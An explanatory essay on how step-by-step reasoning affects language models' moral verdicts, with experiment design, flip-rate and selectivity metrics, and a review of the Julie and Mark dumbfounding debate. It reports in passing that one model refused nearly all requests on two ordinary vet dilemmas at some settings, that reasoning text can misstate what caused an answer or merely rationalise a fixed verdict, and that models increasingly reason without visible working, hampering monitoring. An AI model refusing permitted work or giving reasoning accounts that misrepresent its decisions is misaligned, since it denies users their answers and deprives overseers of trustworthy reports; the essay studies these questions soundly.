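# How step-by-step reasoning affects language models' sensitivity to moral features

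## What reasoning might change in a moral verdict

Many language models now write out some reasoning before they answer a moral question. Researchers want to know whether that reasoning changes what the answer depends on. They usually alter one detail of a dilemma and check whether the model's answer changes.

In a familiar kind of dilemma, floodwater is heading for a campsite where five people are asleep. Carla, who operates the dam, can open a gate and divert the water down a side channel, where it will drown one man who is fishing. Should Carla open the gate?

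Suppose a model answers yes, giving as its reason that it is better to save five lives than one. Its verdict, or final judgment on the dilemma, is yes. Its cited principle, the moral rule or consideration it gives as its reason, is that more lives count for more than fewer. A perturbation is a controlled change to one feature of a dilemma or of its presentation, such as putting one sleeper in the campsite instead of five, or changing only Carla's name to Denise.

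The number of sleepers is a morally relevant feature, meaning one that should affect the verdict under the principle being tested. If that principle is to save more lives, the number edit removes the reason for saying yes, since one person now dies either way. The operator's name is a morally irrelevant feature, so changing it should leave the verdict as it was. UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of the University of Alabama at Birmingham, gives an everyday example. Lying to a spouse is usually wrong but may be fine if the lie protects a surprise party, while telling the lie on a Monday rather than a Tuesday makes no moral difference.

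Irrelevant details must be chosen with care, because a detail that is trivial in one dilemma can matter in another. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) altered dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask strangers to judge their conduct, and the weather was among the details they treated as trivial. The weather is irrelevant to most family quarrels, but it matters in a story about a flood. Two reviewers therefore read 100 of the altered dilemmas, and both judged that the core conflict was intact in every one.

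The number of sleepers is relevant only under some moral principles. Someone who thinks it is always wrong to kill one person to save others will keep the gate shut whether there are five sleepers or one. Whether a feature is relevant always depends on a principle, or on a standard that the experimenters have agreed on.

Researchers can also change the wording of a case while keeping every fact the same. "Five of the six will live" and "one of the six will die" describe the same result of opening the gate. A model that answers yes to one wording and no to the other shows a framing effect, which is a change in verdict caused only by how the case is presented.

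*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Guyot and colleagues, 2026) defines moral sensitivity as the ability to identify the morally relevant features of a situation and use them as the basis for action. The study tested only the identification. Eight models read short moral cases, with and without distractions such as unrelated stories or old chat histories. The distractions often changed how many features the models listed, but the content of the lists stayed much the same. This is encouraging, though a model could list a feature such as the number of sleepers every time and still give a verdict that does not depend on it.

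### Answering with and without written reasoning

A direct answer is a verdict with no written reasoning before it. The simplest alternative is chain-of-thought prompting, which Wei and colleagues described in 2022, where the user tells the model to write out its reasoning before the verdict. Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, don't need this instruction because their developers trained them to reason at length before they answer. Many models also have a thinking mode, a setting that turns this reasoning on or allows more of it. The reasoning trace is the resulting text, or the provider's summary of it.

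The amount of reasoning that thinking mode produces varies widely between models. When Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, switched on light reasoning in five models, the average length of the reasoning ranged from 33 tokens (words or pieces of words) per answer for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 2,639 for Qwen3.5.

Reasoning can change a verdict because a language model writes one token at a time and computes the probabilities for the next token from all the text before it, including what it has already written. Call the dilemma *d*, the reasoning *r* and the verdict *v*. When the model answers directly, it draws its verdict from P(*v* | *d*), the probability of each verdict given the dilemma. When it reasons first, it draws *r* from P(*r* | *d*) and then draws the verdict from P(*v* | *d*, *r*). If *r* contains a sentence that compares five deaths with one, a yes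 may become more likely than it was from the story alone. If *r* dwells on the fisherman's children, a no may become more likely. A model that answers directly still processes the whole story before it writes yes or no, and it may well weigh the numbers, but it has no reasoning text of its own to draw on.

Madur's prompt asked for the verdict first, then a few sentences of reasoning and a statement of the principle applied. Text that comes after the verdict cannot affect it, so with thinking off, the model gives its verdict before writing any reasoning that could change it. Its direct answer still includes a justification, which researchers can compare with the one the same model gives after thinking.

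Earlier text can influence a verdict without being a good reason for it. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) makes this distinction for people, treating human deliberation as a chain of thought. On a rationalist view, the thoughts that lead to a choice are cogent reasons for it, while on an intuitionist view they may or may not justify it. Similarly, a model's trace that digresses into the fisherman's hobbies could change the verdict without supplying any reason for it.

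### Three hypotheses

One possibility is that reasoning leads the model to apply the principle it cites. For example, it writes that more lives count for more, counts the lives, and gives the verdict that follows. If this guidance hypothesis is right, the model's verdicts should track the number of lives more reliably when it reasons than when it answers directly.

According to the correction hypothesis, a direct answer may depend on incidental phrasing or details, and writing the facts out plainly could remove their influence. Two versions of the same case would then lead to the same restatement and the same verdict. Reasoning would therefore correct framing effects, and should also correct the effects of trivial edits, such as a changed name. It would not necessarily make the model more responsive to the number of sleepers.

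According to the elaboration hypothesis, the verdict is already fixed when the model begins to write, and reasoning only lengthens the defence of it. This is post-hoc rationalisation. The reasoning can seem to influence the verdict, because a trace that argues for yes tends to end in yes, even if the model was leaning towards yes before it wrote the argument.

The predictions below compare reasoning with direct answers, and assume that the model cites the saving of more lives.

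| Hypothesis | Five sleepers become one | Carla becomes Denise | Written justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | Verdict changes more dependably, as the principle requires | Verdict stays the same | States the principle and the count; the verdict follows from them in both versions |
| Correction | No particular change in response | Fewer verdicts change | Restates the same facts under either name and gives the name no weight |
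| Elaboration | Same response as in direct answers | Same response as in direct answers | Longer, and supports whatever the verdict was; the principle may shift to fit |

The three hypotheses predict different verdicts only where the direct answer leaves room for improvement. If a model's direct answer is already yes for five sleepers and no for one, whatever the operator's name, reasoning has nothing to correct, so finding no change is poor evidence for elaboration. None of the three hypotheses predicts that reasoning will make verdicts worse, but it could, because a longer text gives irrelevant details more chances to influence the verdict.

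The justification is weak evidence when read alone, because a model that has learned how moral arguments sound can supply a principle for either verdict. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) discusses what Haas and colleagues call the facsimile problem, the worry that a model may imitate the surface form of moral reasoning without stable commitments underneath. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) offers some evidence for this worry. It scored models' explanations on psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's scale, which ranks moral reasoning in stages from self-interest to abstract principle. The explanations clustered in the top two stages, which most adults do not reach, and some models gave them for choices typical of a lower stage. Other experiments have found that reasoning text can be inaccurate about what caused an answer. Researchers therefore have to read the justification alongside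 the verdict in both versions of the dilemma.

The three hypotheses can all be true, each of different dilemmas. In Madur's test, the five models agreed on 79 of 100 scenarios with thinking off and split on the other 21. Where the models agreed, reasoning may plausibly mostly justify verdicts they would have reached anyway, while where they split, it may help determine some of the verdicts.

### Haidt on reasons after the fact

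The elaboration hypothesis comes from research on human moral judgment. Kohlberg and his followers held that people reach moral judgments by reasoning. *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (Haidt, 2001) argues instead that people judge by intuition, with approval or disapproval appearing in the mind at once and without awareness of any steps. They reason later, often because somebody has asked for their reasons, and look for support for the judgment they have already made.

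Haidt thought private reasoning could change a moral judgment in two ways, both rare. Someone may reason to a conclusion by force of logic, mostly when their first intuition is weak and they have mental capacity to spare. Or they may imagine another person's position and so trigger a new intuition that competes with the first. Later experiments have looked for such changes of mind in people who reflect before judging.

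His best-known evidence is moral dumbfounding, which he and two colleagues defined as "the stubborn and puzzled maintenance of a moral judgment without supporting reasons". Their interviewers told a story about Julie and Mark, adult siblings who have consensual sex once, use two forms of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most listeners condemned the act and cited some harm. When the interviewer pointed out that the story ruled out that harm, many ran out of reasons but kept their judgment. Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) report in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark* that only 20% of listeners accepted the siblings' conduct at the start and 32% at the end, but they argue that the listeners had reasons all along.

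Royzman and colleagues reply that people did not believe the story. In one of their studies, 21 of 28 students condemned the act, and 15 of these chose a statement that they had no strong reason but felt it was wrong. Yet all 21 doubted that the act would have no bad consequences. Most of those asked about this mismatch said they had felt pressed to answer as though no harm had occurred. In a further study, the researchers looked for people who lacked a reason to condemn the act because they accepted that it was harmless and believed that breaking a norm is wrong only if it harms someone. Only 14 of 53 students met both conditions. Four of them condemned the siblings anyway, and after follow-up interviews only one still fitted the definition of dumbfounding.

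That seriously undermines the original interviews, but it depends on Royzman and colleagues' assumption that a person who endorses a reason when asked has that reason. In *Reasons or Rationalisations*, McHugh, McGann and colleagues object that people readily endorse reasons that played no part in their decision. They imagine a man who turns down a swim because it is too much effort. His friend adds that a surfing competition will have filled the beach anyway. The man agrees that this is another reason not to go, even though it played no part in his decision.

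McHugh and colleagues therefore asked 110 people to explain their judgment of the siblings in their own words before presenting the counter-arguments and the questions about harm. Excluding everyone who endorsed a suitable principle, as Royzman and colleagues had, left 14 people, none of whom was dumbfounded. Excluding only those who had also mentioned the principle in their written explanation left 52, eight of whom admitted to having no reason for their judgment. Of the 22 people in the full sample who ended by finding nothing wrong with the siblings' conduct, 12 had endorsed a belief that should have led them to condemn it.

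Eight people in 52 is a small share, and the story is extreme, so dumbfounding looks real but uncommon and is weak evidence for a claim about moral judgment in general. Haidt had other evidence, notably research on how people seek out arguments for what they already believe. The elaboration hypothesis shares only the order of events with Haidt's account, with the verdict first and the reasons after, so it could hold even if a language model feels no flash of disgust.

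The debate over Julie and Mark also suggests a stricter test of whether a reason affects a judgment. McHugh and colleagues argue that if a principle guides someone's judgment, it should do so consistently in other situations where it applies. This is hard to check with people, who remember their earlier answers and may feel obliged to stick to them. With a model, a researcher can present Carla's dilemma and the version with a single sleeper in separate conversations, so that the model has no memory of the first when it answers the second.

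## Comparing the same model with reasoning off and on

To see how reasoning affects a model's verdict on Carla's dilemma, researchers need one verdict given after written reasoning and one given without it. They can get this pair by prompting a model to reason, by turning on its thinking mode, or by adding a second model that was trained to reason, but each method also changes something besides the reasoning.

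### Prompting, switching or changing models

Chain-of-thought prompting is the easiest method to set up. The researcher gives a model a dilemma, then repeats it in a new conversation with an extra line, such as "think about what is at stake before you answer". The model's weights are the same both times, but the extra line hints that something important is at stake, which might change the verdict even without the reasoning. The model also writes several hundred more words before it answers, and extra text of any kind could have an effect.

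*Principled Under Pressure* (2026) has a good control for the extra text that reasoning produces. The experiment concerns models that act against their own moral judgment under pressure. Some prompts asked the model to reason about the stakes before choosing, with room for 512 tokens. Others gave it the same room but asked only for a detailed restatement of the situation. In both models that had the problem, reasoning moved choices closer to the model's own judgment than restating did, so length alone can't explain the effect. The hint in the prompt to consider the stakes may explain part of it. In one of the two models, OLMo-3, naming the relevant norm produced about a third of the improvement that reasoning did, though the estimate is imprecise (18% to 64%).

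In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) found that models' reasoning before a verdict tends to be deontological, appealing to duties and rules, while their explanations after the verdict tend to appeal to consequences. The two kinds of text are therefore likely to differ even where the verdicts agree.

A same-model comparison keeps the model's weights fixed and changes only the reasoning setting. Switching on thinking mode is the cleanest way to do this because the prompt also stays the same, but the provider decides what the switch does. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, collected about 1.35 million answers to 20 moral dilemmas from ten models under 23 configurations. When asked to rate two dilemmas involving a vet, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused at least 471 of 480 requests with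 thinking off or at low effort, and none with a thinking budget of 8,000 tokens. Yet the median answer under that budget used only seven reasoning tokens. The setting itself seems to have changed which questions the model would answer, and a researcher who saw only the answers might attribute the change to the reasoning.

Comparing a reasoning model with a different, ordinary model is the most confounded approach, because the two may also differ in size, training data and safety training, any of which could explain a difference in verdicts. Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl reported in 2025 that OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini gave more utilitarian answers than GPT-4o, favouring the greatest total benefit, here the most lives saved. They tested the models on the trolley problem, where someone can divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one, and the footbridge problem, where the only way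 to stop the trolley is to push a stranger into its path.

Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, reran the study and found that GPT-4o's low score on the trolley problem came from safety refusals. The prompt had asked "Should I…?", which GPT-4o treated as a request for advice. When Himmelreich asked whether the act was morally permissible, GPT-4o gave the utilitarian answer 99% of the time. The difference on the footbridge problem mostly held up. Reasoning may explain it, but so may any other difference between the models. Comparing DeepSeek's V3 with R1 reduces those other differences, because DeepSeek built both on the same base model, but it doesn't eliminate them.

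Comparing reasoning models with non-reasoning models can give quite a different impression from comparing the same model with reasoning off and on. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) asked 12 models which of two patients should get a kidney, or whether to leave the choice to chance. One patient had a clean record, and the other had drunk heavily, used drugs or smoked. Reasoning models chose the patient with the clean record 9.4% of the time and non-reasoning models 24.7%, which looks like a sizeable effect of reasoning. But Llama-4-Scout, a non-reasoning model, chose that patient almost every time and alone accounts for nearly half of the gap. In the seven model families that Hosseini and colleagues tested with thinking off and on, chance was by far the most common choice in both settings. Thinking made the models slightly more likely to choose it, if it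 had any effect.

### Madur's test of five models

Madur tested five models on 100 scenarios, using the provider's switch to turn reasoning off and on. The scenarios include 15 trolley-style cases, 25 about harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, and ten about current controversies such as gene editing and autonomous weapons. Another 20 form ten pairs, each telling one story in two different wordings. The last 30 form ten sets of three, with a character's demographic details varied within each set. Madur wrote all the scenarios, often from classic philosophical examples that were almost certainly in the models' training data, and no panel of ethicists checked them.

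Each model answered every scenario three times with thinking off and three times with it on, and Madur compared the majority verdicts. Of 3,000 calls, 2,963 produced a usable answer. The models gave a yes-or-no judgment with reasons, rated their confidence, and chose one of six labels, including utilitarian and deontological, for the ethical framework they had applied.

| Model | Setting, off → on | Average reasoning tokens, on | Verdict changed | Framework label changed |
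|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No thinking setting → budget of 1,024 tokens | 33 | 1% | 9% |
| GPT-5.5 | Effort "none" → "medium" | 84 | 6% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Thinking "minimal" → "low" | 532 | 1% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Reasoning disabled → enabled | 912 | 8% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Reasoning disabled → enabled | 2,639 | 9% | 15% |

Thinking mode left at least nine in ten verdicts unchanged. It also barely changed how much the models agreed with each other overall. Madur measured this agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Alpha was 0.78 with thinking off and 0.79 with it on.

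These averages don't show that most of the changes were on scenarios where the models already disagreed. With thinking off, the models agreed on 79 scenarios and disagreed on 21. Turning thinking on changed 25 majority verdicts across the five models. Only four of those changes, each from a different model, were on the 79 agreed scenarios, so the other 21 must have been on the disputed ones. About one verdict in five changed on the disputed scenarios, compared with one in a hundred on the agreed ones.

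I would expect something like this if reasoning mattered mostly in close cases. But close cases are also where a model's answer is most likely to change by chance.

Repeating an identical prompt changed up to seven verdicts per 100 in a single configuration, so a fair test has to allow for that much random variation.

### Disputed scenarios, paraphrases and demographic details

On the 21 disputed scenarios, thinking seemed to reduce disagreement among the five models. The average number of model pairs that agreed, out of ten, rose from 5.4 to 6.7. Agreement rose on ten scenarios, fell on four and did not change on seven. The net gain is equivalent to a lone dissenter joining the other four models on about seven scenarios, since each such change raises the number of agreeing pairs from six to ten.

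The statistical support for it is weak. Madur reports a p-value of 0.026, meaning that a shift this large would occur about 2.6% of the time if thinking made no difference. But the study contains about 20 comparisons, and a standard correction for that many would require a p-value below 0.0025. Alpha on these scenarios rose from 0.08 to 0.23, but the 95% interval for the rise is −0.05 to 0.36, which includes zero.

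Another problem is that the disputed scenarios were chosen because the models disagreed on them with thinking off, and some of that disagreement was probably noise. A second run with thinking still off would be likely to show more agreement on them too. The 79 unanimous scenarios have the opposite problem, since agreement on them could only fall, and it did on four. A better test would pick the disputed scenarios from one set of runs with thinking off, then compare runs with thinking on against a fresh set with it off.

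Every model gave matching verdicts on nine or ten of the ten paraphrase pairs, with thinking on or off. Claude and DeepSeek went from ten with thinking off to nine with it on, and the other three did not change. A difference of one pair is too small to show that reasoning made Claude or DeepSeek worse. These results also barely test the correction hypothesis, because wording had almost no influence on these models even with thinking off.

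Madur puts more weight on the demographic results. DeepSeek gave inconsistent verdicts on 30% of the sets of three with thinking off and 10% with it on. GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5 both went from 20% to 10%, while Claude and Gemini stayed at 10%. But there were only ten sets, so DeepSeek's threefold reduction is a difference of two sets, and the total improvement across all five models is four. No model got worse, which is encouraging, but four cases are too few to justify recommending that thinking be turned on for the sake of fairness, as Madur comes close to doing.

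Consistency may not have been the right answer in every set. In one published example, a person takes food from a supermarket. The person is an unemployed parent whose children have not eaten for two days in the first version, a working-class parent whose pay is late in the second, and a middle-class professional who doesn't pay in the third. With thinking off, DeepSeek excused the two parents and condemned the professional, which counts as inconsistency. But the professional's family isn't hungry, and need is morally relevant on most views of theft, so a model that responded to it would be doing well. If thinking made the three verdicts match, the score would improve, but the moral judgment might get worse.

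### Changes in the framework label

In all five models, turning reasoning on changed the framework label more often than the verdict. Madur concludes that reasoning changes how a model labels its rationale more often than it changes the decision. This would be consistent with the elaboration hypothesis.

The labels are too unstable to show this on their own. A model choosing among six labels has more ways to change its answer than one choosing between yes and no. Repeating an identical prompt changed the label on 4% to 22% of scenarios, depending on the configuration, so noise could account for label changes of 9% to 19%. The labels also didn't shift in a common direction. DeepSeek's utilitarian share rose from 43% to 48%, GPT-5.5 used both of the main labels a little more, and the other three models hardly changed.

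Madur also checked whether the labels matched the reasoning traces by counting terms typical of each theory, such as "greatest good" for utilitarian and "dignity" for deontological. In traces that contained such terms, the label matched the most frequent vocabulary at least 90% of the time for DeepSeek, Gemini and Qwen3.5, 58% for GPT-5.5 and 24% for Claude. Claude's figure is very weak evidence because only 25 of its 286 traces contained any of the terms. Claude tends to write about respecting a person's choices without naming a theory.

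Hosseini and colleagues offer better evidence that thinking can change a model's assessment without changing its decision. They asked the models to rate, from 1 to 5, how responsible the second patient was for the behaviour, for the illness and for missing out on the kidney. Thinking raised the ratings in five of the seven families, by more than 0.7 points on average for Claude Haiku and DeepSeek Flash. It made almost no difference for Claude Opus and Gemini Flash-Lite. The models still overwhelmingly chose to allocate the kidney by chance. A model can consistently hold that a patient is responsible and that responsibility shouldn't decide who gets treatment, so this result need not be rationalisation. But a test that recorded only the choice would have missed most of the effect of thinking.

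### How much reasoning the switch delivers

Claude's 1% in the table above is poor evidence of stability under longer reasoning, because Claude wrote an average of only 33 reasoning tokens. Huang found that the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, used no reasoning tokens on 96.5% of calls at low effort. Only the maximum setting produced a substantial amount, with a median of 656 tokens. At that setting, the model's bias towards whichever answer came second on the page fell from 0.13 to 0.02, where 1 is the largest possible bias, but its bias towards a particular answer word remained.

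The setup of Madur's study also led the models to do unequal amounts of reasoning, though this was unintended. The plan was to use each provider's lightest reasoning setting, but GPT-5.5 ran at "medium" even though Huang's tests show it also has a "low" setting. Qwen3.5 wrote 80 times as much as Claude. Ranking the five models by how many verdicts changed would therefore confuse how readily a model's verdicts respond to reasoning with how much reasoning it did. Comparing each model with itself avoids this problem.

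The comparison can also mislead because models may still reason when thinking is "off". Gemini 3 Flash has no true off switch, so its 1% figure comes from comparing minimal thinking with slightly more. Other models reason in the visible answer when their thinking is off. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, gave maths and science problems to three sizes of Qwen3 with thinking off, and a second model judged that 92% to 100% of the answers still contained reasoning. On competition maths, Qwen3-8B wrote about 4,000 tokens per answer with thinking off, more than twice as many as an ordinary model of similar size. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) describes the off mode of such models as a softened form of thinking.

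At least one of those maths prompts told the model to reason step by step, so some leakage is unsurprising. A moral test can prevent most of it by requiring the verdict first. Madur's prompt did this and also forbade any preamble, which is probably enough. However, the answer had to be in JSON, a data format that allows fields in any order, so a model could have written another field before the verdict. The released responses can be checked to see what each model wrote first.

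A model may have reasoned even if it gives only a one-word verdict. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible working. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links this ability to better base models. A model with this ability can presumably also compare five deaths with one without writing out its reasoning.

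In the kidney study, non-reasoning models gave the kidney to the other patient 37.4% of the time when the second patient had known the risks of the behaviour, and 12.6% of the time when the second patient had no way of knowing. Those models responded to a feature that many people would call morally relevant without writing a reasoning trace. Switching thinking off and on therefore tests what writing the reasoning out adds, but it can't show what the model would do with no reasoning of any kind.

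### What a tester should record

Testers should record the exact model version and the test dates, because a model's behavior can change while its name stays the same. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, began refusing the vet dilemmas between two rounds of Huang's tests. Only one of the ten models Huang tested had a date in its name. Testers should also record how they accessed the model. When Huang used a client program that added its own context to each request, Gemini 3 Flash's moral ratings moved by an average of 0.34 on a scale from −1 to 1.

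The record should include the exact reasoning parameter used in each mode, since "light thinking" can mean a token budget, an effort level or a simple switch. It should also include the number of reasoning tokens used on each call. The share of calls with no reasoning tokens is also worth reporting, because an average can hide the fact that the model reasoned on only a few calls.

A tester needs to check output order in the raw answers, for the reason already given. Temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into choosing each token, should be the same in both modes of a given model. Anthropic's extended thinking does not allow a temperature of zero, so a tester who used zero with thinking off and the default with thinking on would change temperature as well as reasoning. Madur used the provider's default for Claude and GPT-5.5 and zero for the other three models.

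Finally, testers should record how much of the reasoning trace they could see. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares what providers showed in May 2026. Anthropic could return the full text, a summary or nothing, and the default depended on the model. OpenAI gave a summary and a count of the hidden tokens. Madur had full traces from DeepSeek and Qwen3.5 but summaries from GPT-5.5 and Claude, so a word missing from one of Claude's traces may have been in the full reasoning but left out of the summary.

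## Measuring a change in sensitivity

Once testers have a model's verdicts with reasoning off and on, they need a number for how much an edit matters. The usual one is the flip rate, the share of dilemmas on which the edit changes the verdict. If *v* is the verdict on the original version of a dilemma and *v*′ the verdict on the edited version, then over *n* dilemmas

flip rate = (number of dilemmas where *v*′ ≠ *v*) ÷ *n*

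Flip rates for two edits are hard to compare if one edit is much bigger than the other. Rewriting half of the story about the dam will probably change more verdicts than renaming Carla, even if neither edit matters morally. *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength* (2026) deals with this by having a language model rate the strength of each edit and calculating a separate flip rate at each strength. Moral tests could use the same method, since relevant edits often change more of the story than irrelevant ones.

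### The noise floor

Some verdicts change without any edit. The noise floor is the flip rate when the "edited" version is simply the same prompt again:

noise floor = (number of dilemmas where the rerun verdict ≠ *v*) ÷ *n*

The noise floor and the flip rate need to use the same kind of comparison. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that surface edits, such as a change in the weather, flipped 7.5% of verdicts, which they place largely within a noise floor of 4% to 13%. But their floor counts a dilemma if any of three identical runs disagreed, while their flip rate compares one run on the edited version with the majority of three. Suppose a model gives a stray verdict one time in twenty. Three identical runs will then disagree on about 14% of dilemmas, but a single new run will differ from the majority on only about 6%. If the floor were measured the same way as the flip rate, the surface edits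 might well show a visible effect.

Models also differ in how much their answers vary when the prompt stays the same. When Huang sent identical prompts days or weeks apart with reasoning off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answer 98.8% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna 85.6%. Testers should measure this baseline variation with reasoning on and off, because reasoning could make verdicts steadier or more erratic without changing which features affect them.

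Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove noise. At temperature zero, a model that otherwise says yes 51% of the time would always say yes, and a tiny edit that lowered that rate to 49% would look like a complete reversal. Running each prompt several times is better, though it has limits. In one of Miller's examples, running each question four times instead of once halves the variance of the average score, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

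### Why fewer flips can be worse

A model that says yes to everything never flips. Kilov and colleagues make the same point about their own test, in which a model that always wrote generic, template-like answers would look perfectly stable while having no moral sensitivity at all. A lower flip rate is therefore not in itself an improvement. Selectivity takes account of both kinds of edit:

selectivity = flip rate for relevant edits − flip rate for irrelevant edits

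The model that always says yes scores zero. A model that answers by tossing a coin also scores zero, because its answer flips half the time regardless of the edit. The noise floor also largely cancels out, since it raises both flip rates.

The following figures are invented. They show two ways in which reasoning could change a model's verdicts.

| | Relevant edits | Irrelevant edits | Selectivity |
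|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answers | 40% | 15% | 25 points |
| Reasoning, outcome A | 50% | 12% | 38 points |
| Reasoning, outcome B | 28% | 9% | 19 points |

In outcome B, reasoning makes the model less responsive to both kinds of edit. For every 100 edits of each kind, it prevents six flips that shouldn't have happened and 12 that probably should have. If the irrelevant edits are changes of wording, a tester who looked only at framing effects would still prefer B, because those effects shrink the most there. The ratio of relevant to irrelevant flips also makes B look like an improvement, since it rises from 2.7 with direct answers to 3.1 with reasoning.

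A relevant flip also has to go in the direction the principle predicts. If the principle is to save more lives, replacing five sleepers with one should turn a yes into a no. Suppose 38 of the 40 flips with direct answers go that way and two go the other way, for a net of 36. If outcome A's 50 flips split 35 to 15, the net is only 20, and reasoning would have raised selectivity while making the verdicts less consistent with the principle.

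Flip rates also miss any change too small to reverse the verdict. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) therefore measures how much an edit raises or lowers the probability of the rule-breaking choice. A rise from 10% to 40% counts as a 30-point shift, even though the majority verdict stays the same. The edits included turning a stranger into a family member, and across 22 models most shifts made rule-breaking 5 to 15 points more likely. The models answered without reasoning first, but the differences were only marginal in a check with reasoning turned on. This is some evidence that reasoning does little to change how models respond to relevant features. It can't show how reasoning affects selectivity, because the edits were all meant to be relevant.

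### The interaction between feature and mode

A regression can put the feature and the reasoning mode into one equation:

P(yes) = β₀ + β₁ × feature + β₂ × mode + β₃ × (feature × mode)

In Carla's case, *feature* is 0 for five sleepers and 1 for one sleeper, and *mode* is 0 for direct answers and 1 for reasoning. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the edit lowers the model's yes rate from 80% to 50% when it answers directly and from 85% to 35% when it reasons. Then β₁, the effect of the edit on direct answers, is −30 points. β₂, the effect of reasoning on the original story, is +5 points. The interaction coefficient β₃ is −20 points because the edit lowers the yes rate by 20 points more when the model reasons. A negative β₃ is an improvement here because the principle predicts fewer yeses after the edit. A study that reported only β₂ would show that reasoning made the model slightly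 more likely to say yes to opening the gate in the original story, but would not show whether reasoning changed its sensitivity to the number of sleepers.

Flips in opposite directions cancel out in this equation. If changing a name turned as many yeses into noes as noes into yeses, its coefficient would be zero, however many verdicts flipped. Testers can detect these flips with a second regression that predicts whether the verdict flips, using the edit's relevance as a predictor in place of the feature. The interaction coefficient in this regression is the change in selectivity, which is +13 points in outcome A and −6 in outcome B.

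Researchers often use logistic regression for yes-or-no outcomes, but it measures effects in odds, which can move in a different direction from percentage points. In outcome B, the odds ratio between relevant and irrelevant flips rises from 3.8 to 3.9, while selectivity falls by six percentage points. Anyone who fits a logistic model should convert the results to percentage points before saying whether selectivity improved.

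### How many dilemmas a test needs

The model answers the same dilemmas in both modes, so the fairest test compares its two scores on each dilemma. Miller recommends this pairing wherever it is feasible. If the scores in two conditions have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, pairing them halves the variance of the difference. To measure selectivity, a tester can score each dilemma 1 if the relevant edit flipped the verdict and 0 if it didn't, then subtract 1 if the irrelevant edit flipped it. The tester then subtracts each dilemma's direct-answer score from its reasoning score. The average of these differences is the change in selectivity, and its standard error is their standard deviation divided by √*n*, where *n* is the number of dilemmas.

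Here *n* is the number of base dilemmas, no matter how many versions of each the model answered. A model is likely to succeed or fail on all ten versions of Carla's story together, so they provide much less information than ten separate stories. In one reading benchmark, Miller found that accounting for such clusters tripled the standard error. Huang's 1.35 million answers provide at most 18 independent clusters per comparison.

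A tester with several versions of each story can estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole stories. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does this, and also runs its analysis on two samples from the same model, where there is no true difference. The equivalent here would be to compare two sets of direct answers from the same model. If the analysis finds a change in selectivity between them, something is wrong with it. Another way to handle clusters, here the versions of each story, is a mixed-effects model, which gives each story its own baseline. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) points out that this assumes a similar correlation within every cluster, which may not hold.

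Testing many models and features also makes false positives more likely. With 20 independent tests at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false positive is 64% even if reasoning has no effect. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which is why Kilov and colleagues used 0.0012. Holm's method is less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with that divided threshold, uses a slightly higher threshold for each p-value after it, and stops at the first one that fails. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing models, applies such corrections to every comparison, including those a researcher might have preferred to leave out.

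Miller's sample-size formula gives a rough idea of the number of dilemmas needed. For a 5% false-positive rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real change of size δ, it comes to

*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × *V* ÷ δ² ≈ 7.85 × *V* ÷ δ²

where *V* is the variance of the difference between modes across dilemmas. Suppose reasoning alters whether an edit flips the verdict on 20% of dilemmas, so that *V* is about 0.2. Detecting a five-point change in one flip rate (δ = 0.05) then takes about 630 dilemmas. Selectivity combines two flip rates, so if they are equally variable and independent, *V* doubles and the test needs about 1,250.

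On the same assumptions, the ten paraphrase pairs in Madur's study could reliably detect only changes of about 40 points or more. Running each dilemma more times helps when the verdicts vary from run to run. In another of Miller's examples, taking ten answers to each of 198 questions instead of one nearly halves the smallest detectable difference.

### When the answer label looks like a moral view

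All these calculations assume that the recorded verdict reflects the model's judgement of the act. But a model that answers "no" when asked whether it approves of opening the gate might be rejecting the act, or it might be biased towards the word "no" or the last option. If reasoning weakens its bias towards "no", it will say "yes" more often and seem more willing to sacrifice one person for five. Tests that compare acting with failing to act have the same problem when "yes" always stands for acting, as do statistical models that separate a preference for inaction from sensitivity to consequences and norms.

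Huang's study separates these possibilities by reversing each logically irrelevant factor in balanced pairs. Some prompts ask whether the model approves of an act and others ask whether it opposes it. Half list "yes" first and half list "no" first. A coherent model that says "yes" to one question says "no" to the other. The bias score runs from −1 to 1, and a model that always said "no" to both questions would score −1.

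With thinking off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −0.91 when "yes" came first and about −0.48, calculated from Huang's figures, when "no" came first. Half the sum of these scores, −0.70, measures the model's bias toward the word "no" regardless of order. Half the difference, −0.21, measures its bias toward whichever answer comes last.

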